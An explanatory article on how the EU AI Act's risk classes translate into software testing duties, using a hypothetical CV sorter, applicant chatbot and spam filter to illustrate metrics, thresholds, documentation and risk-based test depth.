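# Risk-based testing of AI systems under the EU AI Act

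## Risk classes, software testing and learned components: the background

Risk-based testing means choosing what to test in software, how, and how much, based on how likely a failure is and how severe its consequences would be. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act) makes a version of this practice a legal duty. It sorts AI systems by risk, and companies that sell high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough.

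The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and, in its overview *AI Act*, calls it the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

In the definitions that the Commission reproduces in *Article 3*, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A frequent failure that only annoys people can therefore pose less risk than a rare one that causes somebody to lose a job or die.

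### The four risk classes

Official summaries of the Act usually show a pyramid with four risk levels, but the legal text is less neatly divided. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service that was updated in October 2026, describes separate chapters on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency. The fourth level covers all other AI systems.

Nobody may sell or use a system for a prohibited practice. Social scoring, in which software rates people by their behaviour, is one of nine such practices. The ninth, which Parliament and Council added in 2026, is generating child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Whether this prohibition applies depends partly on how a system behaves, because it also covers an image generator built for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and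 reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must first show that the systems meet a list of requirements. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is one of the European Commission's standard examples of a high-risk system.

The third class carries transparency duties only. It includes customer-service chatbots, which providers must design so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counts four such duties in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. The other three are to mark synthetic content, to give notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest.

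A spam filter is the usual example of a minimal-risk system. The Act adds almost no requirements for such systems, apart from a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

The classes can overlap. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) notes in *Risk levels* that a chatbot inside a high-risk system must meet both the transparency duties and the high-risk requirements.

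### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system becomes high-risk under Article 6 of the Act through either the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends. The article refers to lists in Annexes I and III.

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those for medical devices, toys and radio equipment. An AI system is classed as high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). AI that guides a surgical robot is a clear example.

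The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Under the new wording, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or the non-safety side of quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Parliament and Council also moved machinery to Section B of the annex, where sector law governs and most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

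Annex III works by use. It covers, among other things, certain systems for exams and school admission, credit scoring, biometric identification, critical infrastructure and employment. Recruitment and selection of staff are on the list. A listed system can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task;
- an improvement to work that a human has already completed;
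- the detection of patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal traits from personal data. A provider who relies on an exception must document the reasoning before sale and register the system.

The Commission explained where it would draw these lines in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The recruitment examples are more instructive than the general wording. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the Commission treats the ranking as a primary input to their decision. A tool that schedules interviews is exempt because it contributes nothing to the selection. A tool that extracts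 information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is also exempt, but it would presumably lose the exemption if the database listed search results by how well each person suited the vacancy. Such guidelines are not binding, but companies and authorities have little other guidance.

### General-purpose AI models

The risk classes apply to AI systems, while general-purpose AI models have their own rules in a separate chapter. These are models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give a version of it to companies that build on the model (see the annexes listed by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, 2024). Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning significant effects on public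 health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread along the supply chain. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

A language model therefore has no risk class of its own. The same model can be used in both a high-risk system and a minimal-risk one, so what a company must test depends on the system and its purpose.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

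Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, for money or free of charge. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity. If a software company sells a CV sorter to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds a sorter for its own personnel office is both provider and deployer.

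Classification starts from the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. The European Commission's text of the definition covers uses specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and sales materials, so a careless line in a brochure can help move a product into a higher class. The intended purpose also matters to testers because the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. A test result therefore has legal meaning only in relation to a stated use.

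These roles can change, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 analysis of the Act's definitions, treats such changes as a central feature of the regulation. A deployer who takes a chatbot made for answering questions and uses it to screen applicants changes its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Since the amendment, the original provider has to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing, unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use from the start.

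### From requirement to sale

The Act takes its method from product safety law, which has long governed products such as toys and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, for example that a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, most of them still unfinished, are meant to translate these into technical requirements. The provider collects evidence, including test results, in a technical file. Depending on the system, the provider or an independent notified body then carries out a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. After that, the provider affixes the CE marking, a declaration that the product conforms to EU law, and may sell the system.

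This sequence suits a product that leaves the factory in its final form. Software changes after sale, so the Act requires providers to collect and review experience from use, and to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

### When the duties apply

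Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, which the Commission repeats in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
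| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
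| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk testing requirements do not yet bind any provider, and some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model remain exempt until the design changes significantly. For example, a CV sorter first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged without meeting the requirements. It is unclear how long a product built on a language model can go without a significant change, because suppliers often replace their models. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

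### What a software test is

A software test has an input, an expected result and a verdict. Suppose a recruitment website accepts applications until midnight on 31 March. A tester submits one application at 23:59 and expects the site to accept it, then submits another at 00:01 on 1 April and expects the site to refuse it. Each test passes if the site responds as expected and fails otherwise. The expected results come from the specification, the written statement of what the software should do. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. Two or three tests around midnight are good evidence of how the site will behave during the rest of the year, because a programmer wrote the rule as a single comparison of dates, which a tester can read.

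A learned component gives no such assurance. Its behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. No line of code defines what makes an applicant worth an interview. A correct verdict on one CV is weak evidence about the next, which may differ in wording, layout or career path in ways nobody listed beforehand. The expected result is also open to dispute, since two experienced recruiters may disagree about the same person. A single failure does not show a defect in the way that a wrongly accepted late application does, because the component is expected to be wrong sometimes. Testers therefore mostly estimate how often a learned component errs and whom its errors affect.

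### Training, validation and test data

This requires data that the component has not learned from. The Act distinguishes between training, validation and testing data. Developers use training data to fit the parameters. They use validation data to compare versions and to adjust settings that training does not fit, such as how long to train. Testing data are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. A developer with 10,000 past applications and the recruiters' decisions on them might train on 8,000, validate on 1,000 and keep the last 1,000 unused until testing.

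Keeping training, validation and test data separate guards against two ways of overestimating a model's accuracy. First, a model can memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones (overfitting). Second, the version with the best validation score may owe part of that score to chance. If twenty versions are each right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to one another, chance alone spreads their scores on 1,000 validation cases by about one percentage point either way, and the best of them will typically score close to 92%. A developer who picks that version would probably see its score fall back to near 90% on fresh test data. Even a clean test set supports conclusions only about cases like those in it, and applications for nursing posts may be very different from the applications for warehouse work that filled the archive.

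### One model in three systems

In a hypothetical example, a software company licenses a large language model from its developer, builds three systems on it, and sells them all to an employer. The company is the provider of each system, the employer is the deployer, and the model's developer is responsible for the model under the rules for general-purpose models.

The first system, a sorter, reads an application and the job description and returns "interview" or "reject". It handles 20,000 applications a year, of which careful recruiters would send 4,000 to interview. Recruiters can overrule it but seldom open the rejected applications. It is high-risk under Annex III, and none of the exceptions can apply because it uses personal data to evaluate people.

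The second is a chatbot that answers 60,000 questions a year from applicants about deadlines, documents and pay. It never receives the applications and sends nothing to the recruiters. It therefore has only transparency duties, much as the Commission's interview scheduler is not high-risk because it takes no part in selection. If the chatbot scored applicants' answers, it would be high-risk, like the sorter. A wrong answer about a deadline can still make someone lose the chance of a job, and the chatbot's class does not reflect that harm.

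The third, a spam filter on the recruiters' mailbox, processes 400,000 messages a year and is minimal risk. Applications arrive through a web form, so a misfiled message does not remove anyone from the competition.

Suppose that each system errs in 1% of cases. The filter misplaces 4,000 messages a year, the chatbot gives 600 wrong answers, and the sorter misjudges 200 people. The sorter makes the fewest errors but is in the strictest class because its errors have more serious consequences. The overall error rate also doesn't show which applicants are misjudged. If all 200 were suitable applicants whom the sorter turned away, it would be 99% accurate but would reject one in twenty of the people it should have sent to interview.

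## What the Act requires to be tested in each class

The Act expressly requires testing for only one of the three recruitment systems, the sorter. Its rules for chatbots do not mention testing, and it lets makers of spam filters decide whether to test. Providers outside the high-risk class may still need test results, because some of the Act's other rules depend on how a system behaves. The clearest example is the 2026 ban on sexual images of real people, under which a failed test can be evidence that selling the system is illegal.

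### Why providers must test high-risk systems

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system, a documented process of finding, estimating and reducing risks throughout the AI system's life. Testing is part of this process and has three purposes under paragraph 6 of the consolidated text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 9*.

The first purpose of testing is to identify "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". Suppose a test shows that a system that sorts job applications often rejects people who have taken a career break. The provider could retrain the system, send such applications to a recruiter, or warn employers about the weakness. To choose, the provider needs to know which applicants the system gets wrong and preferably why, so one overall score is not enough.

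Testing must also ensure that the system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose. The Act does not define the word. In ordinary usage, a sorter that is right 99% of the time for warehouse jobs and 85% of the time for nursing jobs would not be consistent, even if its average accuracy were high.

Finally, testing must ensure that the system meets the other requirements for its class, which include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) argues that such testing makes sense only for technical requirements, since no metric or probabilistic threshold seems to exist for documentation or record-keeping. Schuett is right about thresholds, but a tester can still check whether the sorter logs each decision, using an ordinary software test with a yes-or-no answer.

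Schuett worked from the Commission's 2021 draft and the changes then under discussion. The final Article 9 has an additional paragraph 3, so the testing rules that Schuett discusses as paragraphs 5 and 7 are now paragraphs 6 and 8. The final text omits the draft's paragraph 6, which limited testing procedures to what was necessary for the system's intended purpose. Schuett read that limit as a restatement of the general principle of proportionality. Article 9 no longer contains an explicit upper limit on testing. In its place, the current paragraph 7 allows testing in real-world conditions.

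### When they must test

Paragraph 8 requires providers to test "at any time throughout the development process", as appropriate, and in any event before they sell the system or put it into service. Providers can therefore choose when to test, as long as they complete at least one round before then. For the wider risk management process, Schuett considers two rounds the bare minimum, one during development and one before release. Schuett also sees no objection to outsourcing the testing, but the provider remains liable if it is done badly.

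Failing a test does not in itself breach the Act. Article 2(8), reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. If a provider finds in the laboratory that its applicant-sorting system rejects a third of suitable applicants, it has therefore not broken the Act, as long as it does not sell that version.

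### What they must test against

Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A metric is the quantity a test measures, and a threshold is the value the system has to reach.

Suppose the provider tests the sorter on 1,000 past applications, and careful recruiters would interview 200 of the applicants. The sorter makes ten errors, all of them rejections of suitable people.

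| Metric | Result | Threshold set beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of all decisions | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | At least 98% | Pass |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 10 of 200 (5%) | At most 3% | Fail |
| Unsuitable applicants sent to interview | 0 of 800 (0%) | At most 5% | Pass |

Overall accuracy is a poor metric for a program that chooses people for interview, because most applications are rejected. A program that rejected everybody would be right 80% of the time. A provider who measured only accuracy would find it hard to argue that the metric was appropriate to the program's purpose.

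The word "prior" prevents a provider from seeing the 5% result and then claiming that the limit was already 6%. But the wording does not stop a provider that fails a test from raising the limit to 6% and testing again, because the new threshold would also be set before the new test. The provider would have to show that the looser limit still suited the intended purpose.

The draft that Schuett analysed used "preliminarily defined metrics" instead. Schuett presumed that the drafters chose this wording because best practices did not yet exist and past metrics might not work in the future. The final wording does not support that reading, but the practical problem remains because most of the harmonised standards that could recommend metrics are unfinished.

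"Probabilistic" is harder to interpret. It could mean only that the threshold is a rate, such as 3%, rather than a requirement of zero errors. It could also mean that the provider must allow for chance in the sample. A sorter that truly rejects 3% of suitable applicants would still reject ten or more out of 200 in about 8% of tests, so even the failure in the table is not conclusive. The Act does not say which reading is correct.

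### Which risks count, and how much may remain

Article 9(3) limits the provider's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. If an employer has a hundred suitable applicants and interviews ten, ninety will miss out however well the sorter works, so that risk is outside Article 9. But because information counts as a remedy, the exclusion doesn't cover every risk that arises from the employer's conduct. Recruiters who never open the rejected applications are the employer's responsibility, but the provider could warn against the habit or design the screen to show them a sample.

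Within this limit, the provider must consider the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use and the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An employer who bought the sorter for warehouse jobs may well try it on nursing jobs, so the provider should find out how it behaves on those jobs.

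Schuett proposes that a risk should count as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. For risks that have not yet caused harm, Schuett suggests that the effort to identify them should grow with their potential impact. Neither rule is in the Act, but they would give testers a sensible starting list, beginning with failures that similar systems have already shown.

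Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate, and it must give deployers information and, if necessary, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged acceptable".

If the sorter rejected 3% of 4,000 suitable applicants a year, it would still turn away 120 people. If recruiters reread borderline rejections and caught half of these errors, 60 would remain. The Act does not set an acceptable number or name who judges it, although the provider inevitably makes the first judgement. Schuett borrows a definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, under which acceptability depends on the context and on society's current values. Schuett acknowledges that researchers in AI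 ethics have not settled how fair is fair enough. In Schuett's view, a provider who cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level must stop development, though Article 9 does not state this explicitly.

Providers therefore have to test both before and after each measure. Article 9(4) also requires them to consider how measures for different requirements affect one another, which is a reason to repeat a broad range of tests. A change that makes the sorter harder to deceive may make it less accurate on ordinary applications, and a test only of how easily it is deceived would miss this.

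Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. If an employer uses the sorter for apprenticeships, the applicants will include 16-year-olds with almost no work experience, and testing on an archive of adult CVs would reveal little about how the sorter handles theirs.

### Accuracy and robustness

Most of these tests will measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of each and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Robustness here means that the system keeps working properly despite errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act sets no minimum values. The Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not have to publish figures of its own.

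Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in these two requirements and found that scholars had paid them little attention. One difficulty is plain from the wording, since paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness but paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The second phrase is stricter if taken literally, because a provider could nearly always add another backup. It is also hard to turn into a threshold. A tester can measure how often the sorter fails on badly scanned CVs, but no result would show that the provider had done everything possible.

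Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It lists several kinds of attack specific to AI, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, a high-risk system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, in so far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council repeated this rule in the 2026 amendment.

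Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. It does not require a similar declaration for robustness. The employer can then compare its own experience with the declared accuracy. If the instructions gave only the sorter's 99% overall accuracy, the employer would not learn that the sorter rejects one in twenty suitable applicants.

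When a system continues to learn after sale, its own outputs can influence what it learns next. Suppose a system that sorts job applications learns from recruiters' corrections. If recruiters seldom open the rejected applications, they will correct few of its wrongful rejections, and it might treat the rest as correct. The Act calls this a feedback loop and requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible. Testing the system once before sale, on a fixed set of past applications, would not reveal the loop.

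### Test procedures and test records

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions that keep the provider's work in line with the Act. Article 17(1)(d), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers procedures for examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, and how often they are carried out. Schuett points out that the testing rule in Article 9 covers only the development process, although risk management continues throughout a system's life. Under Article 17, the provider of the sorter must also have a procedure for tests after development and decide how often to run them. The Act does not prescribe an interval.

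The results go into the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Four of its items concern testing directly:

- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness, other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
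- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system.

Under the last two items, a provider could not report only an overall figure of 99% for the sorter, which could conceal worse results for some applicants. It would have to give figures for particular groups of applicants and defend its choice of metric.

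Annex IV does not explicitly mention thresholds. They presumably belong in the description of the risk management system, which the annex lists as a separate item. The annex also does not explicitly require evidence of when the provider chose the thresholds, although Article 9 requires them to be set before testing. A provider that wants to prove it set them first would benefit from dating and signing the test plan too.

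The records must also cover changes that the provider has planned. A provider that intends to retrain the sorter every three months can document the retraining and its effect on performance alongside the tests. Retraining covered in the first conformity assessment does not require a new assessment, but an unplanned change of the underlying language model could.

### When testing bears on a ban

Testing cannot make most prohibited practices legal. Social scoring remains illegal however accurately the software scores people, because the ban depends on what the system is for. The bans on manipulation cover techniques that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, as well as those designed to do so.

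The 2026 ban on child sexual abuse material and on realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent depends on behaviour to a much greater degree. Under the text by the European Parliament and Council, a generator built for other purposes falls under the ban only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The system's design, training or capabilities make such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
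2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

Both conditions depend partly on facts that a provider can investigate by testing. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a single freak result, so a tester who gets past the safeguards once needs to repeat the request and try variations. Recital 12 of the amendment describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. This is difficult to demonstrate without test results. The tests should include attempts to evade the safeguards because, under the recital, providers are expected to take foreseeable circumvention into account.

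The article requires safeguards to prevent the output "reliably", but the recital accepts a sufficient reduction. Neither contains a number. If an image generator blocked 99.9% of 50,000 attempts a month, 50 would succeed, and each might depict a real person. It is unclear whether a court would call these safeguards reliable.

Testers can use the recital's exclusions from the ban on intimate images to decide which outputs count as failures. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or images in which nobody is identifiable. It also does not cover a virtual fitting room that exposes no intimate parts.

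Unlike Article 9, the ban does not require providers to define metrics or keep test logs. A provider whose safeguards happened to work would comply even if it had never tested them. However, it would have little evidence to show an authority after a complaint. Providers must also correct reported misuse, which is hard to do without testing the fix.

Tests for child sexual abuse material are legally risky because the tester may produce material that is illegal to create. Under recital 13, the prohibition should not prevent activities for which national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning a recognised justification for otherwise criminal conduct. The recital gives the example of legitimately using a system in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and evaluation to assess compliance with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, and the same conduct may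 also violate criminal law (recital 15), a company with testers in several countries would have to check the rules in each. The amendment has no equivalent recital for intimate images of adults, but testers can use images of people who have explicitly agreed to the test, because the ban covers only material made without consent.

### Disclosure and marking

Article 50, which contains the transparency duties, does not require tests. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must meet their duties before they place a system on the market, and some kind of check is the obvious way to make sure they do.

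For the applicants' chatbot, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Much of this needs only conventional software tests. A tester opens the chat on a phone and on a computer, in each language, and checks that the notice appears. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) says the moments at which the Commission's guidelines expect disclosure include every new interaction and key steps such as authorisation, so each of these would need a test too. The learned component needs further testing because a chatbot that displays the notice correctly might still answer "yes" when an applicant asks whether it is human. Testers can find out how often this happens only by asking in many different ways.

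Providers need not give notice where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, according to AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. A provider who relies on this exception could ask a sample of users whether they realised AI was being used. The Act does not require such a survey, but it would be stronger evidence than the provider's own opinion.

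The second duty for providers concerns systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Their output must carry a machine-readable mark and be detectable as artificial. On this wording the duty covers the chatbot as well, because it generates text. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and each of these words suggests a different test:

- *Effective*: can a detector find the mark in fresh output?
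- *Interoperable*: can other companies' tools read it?
- *Robust*: does the mark survive cropping, compression or light editing?
- *Reliable*: how often does the detector miss marked content or raise a false alarm on human work?

Article 50 does not set thresholds for any of these. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the methods are judged against what is technically feasible and the state of the art, and providers should update them as standards evolve. A mark that passed in 2026 might therefore be inadequate a few years later, even if it still works as well as it did.

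Providers can follow a code of practice on marking, but doing so does not give them a legal presumption of compliance, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the 2026 amendment. If the Commission finds such a code inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules.

Article 50 also places two duties on deployers. They must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts, and they must tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation no later than their first exposure to it, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. A deployer can check both with ordinary tests of its publishing process and its signs. The Commission's guidelines note that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems are high-risk unless the Act prohibits them, so their providers also have the testing duties of Article 9.

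These requirements do not cover the quality of a chatbot's answers. The applicants' chatbot could give its 600 wrong answers a year and still comply with Article 50, as long as people knew they were talking to a machine and the text carried the required mark.

### Voluntary testing of minimal-risk systems

The Act requires no tests for the spam filter. Article 95 directs the AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, under which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. A company that joins such a code might agree to test its filter against thresholds it has set beforehand. When they promote these codes, the authorities must consider the needs of small and medium-sized firms and, since the 2026 amendment, those of somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

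Schuett thinks providers may sensibly include low-risk systems in their risk management even though they have no duty to. One reason is that a company that already has test procedures for a CV sorter can extend them to a spam filter fairly cheaply. Another is that the AI Act leaves consumer protection and product safety rules untouched, and a customer who loses an important order because of a faulty filter may have a claim under the contract.

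### What makes the duties larger or smaller

The class mainly determines whether a duty exists, not how demanding the tests must be. The CV sorter and a system that controls a city's water supply are both high-risk and come under the same paragraphs of Article 9. The difference comes from paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 8*, which requires high-risk systems to meet the requirements with regard to their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The provider must also take its risk management system into account. A failure rate that might be tolerable in a first selection of CVs could be disastrous in a water supply. The state of the art also changes, so a threshold appropriate for a sorter in 2027 may look lax once competitors' products make half as many errors.

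Providers of AI in products such as medical devices can already combine the Act's tests with those that product law requires. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other EU product laws give equivalent protection, and for which systems the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 may be reduced. It may allow a reduction only where the overall level of protection stays the same.

Company size affects how much effort a provider must put into its procedures. Under the amended Article 17(2), the quality management system may be proportionate to the provider's size, in particular for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. These companies may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation. All providers must still keep the degree of rigour and the level of protection that compliance requires. In a start-up of five people, one engineer may write the test plan,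 run the tests and sign the report, while a large company would have a department for this work. The start-up still needs as many test cases as the large company to show that its sorter rejects no more than 3% of suitable applicants, because sampling error does not depend on company size.

The provider also has some control over how much testing it must do, because it writes the intended purpose. If it restricted the sorter to warehouse jobs, it would no longer have to show that the sorter works well for nursing jobs. It would still have to evaluate the risk of employers using the sorter for nursing jobs if they could be expected to do so anyway. If the provider advertised the sorter "for every vacancy" in its sales brochure, nursing jobs would probably be part of the intended purpose again.

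## How to turn a risk class into test depth

The Act has no rule for converting the high-risk class into a number of test cases. Software engineers faced a similar problem long before the Act, because they rarely have time to test everything. Many rank possible failures and spend most of their effort on the worst. Felderer and Schieferdecker (2019), in *A taxonomy of risk-based testing*, summarize this approach as testing seriously where the risk is high and doing little where there is none.

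Reid, who convenes the ISO working group on software testing, dates risk-based testing to the early 1990s. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international series of software testing standards, now requires all testing to be risk-based. An older approach gave every written requirement equal attention. Reid objects that this approach would test a driverless car's pedestrian avoidance no more rigorously than its entertainment system, and would leave untested any needs the customer forgot to write down. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) applies the series to AI systems and uses their specific risks to choose test methods.

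### The procedure step by step

The provider begins by listing what could go wrong. Reid groups machine learning risks under the data, the model and the development process. For the sorter, the list might include an archive in which recruiters favoured men, a model that has learned to reward long CVs, and an engineer who installs last month's version by mistake. Reid advises asking many different people, because testers are unlikely to test properly for a failure that nobody has thought of. Recruiters, developers and rejected applicants would each know of different failures.

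The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each failure. Felderer and Schieferdecker multiply the two and call the result risk exposure. In Reid's example, a 50% chance of losing $100,000 is a risk of $50,000. Testers rarely have such figures, so most use low, medium and high instead. They can also look for the warning signs that Felderer and Schieferdecker mention, such as complex products, new technology, frequent changes, many earlier defects and inexperienced staff.

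The probability of failure can be easier to estimate for a learned component. Reid doubts that anyone can give a precise probability of failure for part of a software system, but the sorter's provider can run the sorter on a few hundred past applications and count the errors. Severity is harder to estimate. Reid gets severity ratings from "the business", which mostly knows its own losses. But the Act requires the provider to consider harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and an employer may never notice that it has turned away a suitable applicant.

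The provider then ranks the risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the products run from 1 to 9. Reid warns against spending nine times as much effort on a 9 as on a 1, because the scores show only which risk is larger. Even the order can depend on the scale. Suppose the sorter is unlikely to reject people because of a disability, but the harm would be severe (1 × 3 = 3), while losing attachments has medium likelihood and medium severity (2 × 2 = 4). Losing attachments then ranks higher. If the provider scored severity as 1, 3 and 9 instead, the disability failure would rank higher, with 9 against 6. Reid considers informed guesses good enough because the differences between risks are usually large. Such guesses work for the top and bottom of a list, but less well for the middle.

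The provider then chooses a test method and an amount of effort for each failure, or decides not to test for it. According to Reid, leaving risks below a certain score untested is quite common. If testing would cost too much, the developers may redesign or drop the feature. The provider of a high-risk system has less freedom. It must test accuracy, for example, however low it scores the risk.

After the tests, the provider updates the ranking. A pass lowers the estimated probability of a failure but usually leaves its severity unchanged. After a fail, testers should check similar cases, because defects tend to cluster. If the sorter wrongly rejects someone who took parental leave, the tester should also try CVs with gaps for illness or military service. Felderer and Schieferdecker recommend deciding in advance when to stop testing, for instance once the tests have covered every listed risk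 and the remaining risk is low enough. Reid complains that many projects rank their risks at the start and never update the ranking, which Article 9 would not allow for a high-risk system.

### What a provider can scale

Test depth is more than the number of test cases. A provider can scale at least six things, shown here for the sorter:

- **Number of cases:** 200 past applications or 5,000.
- **Strictness of the threshold:** the sorter may reject 5% of suitable applicants, or only 2%.
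- **Breadth of conditions:** typed CVs for one job, or also scanned CVs, other languages and other jobs.
- **Strength of the method:** replaying old applications, or having a specialist search for CVs that the sorter gets wrong.
- **Independence of the tester:** the developer, another team or an outside company.
- **Frequency of retesting:** once before sale, or after every change and every quarter.

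More of one dimension of test depth cannot always make up for less of another. Testing a hiring system on five thousand applications for warehouse jobs reveals little about how it handles applications for nursing jobs, and an outside company that reruns the developer's own test set may miss the same failures as the developer. Some dimensions also depend on each other. A stricter error threshold usually requires more test cases, because a small sample cannot distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one.

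### Industries that grade their testing

Some industries have turned these choices into fixed levels, and aviation has one of the clearest schemes. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Each level has a number of objectives, such as testing the software against its requirements, and for some of these, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

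| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent check | What testing adds to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Tests of the high-level requirements |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Tests of the detailed requirements; every statement in the code runs |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision in the code takes each possible outcome |
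| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition within a decision is shown to affect the outcome by itself |

In aviation, the higher levels mainly add independent checks of work that the lower levels already require. From level C to level A, the highest, the number of objectives rises from 62 to 71, while the number that need an independent check rises from 5 to 30.

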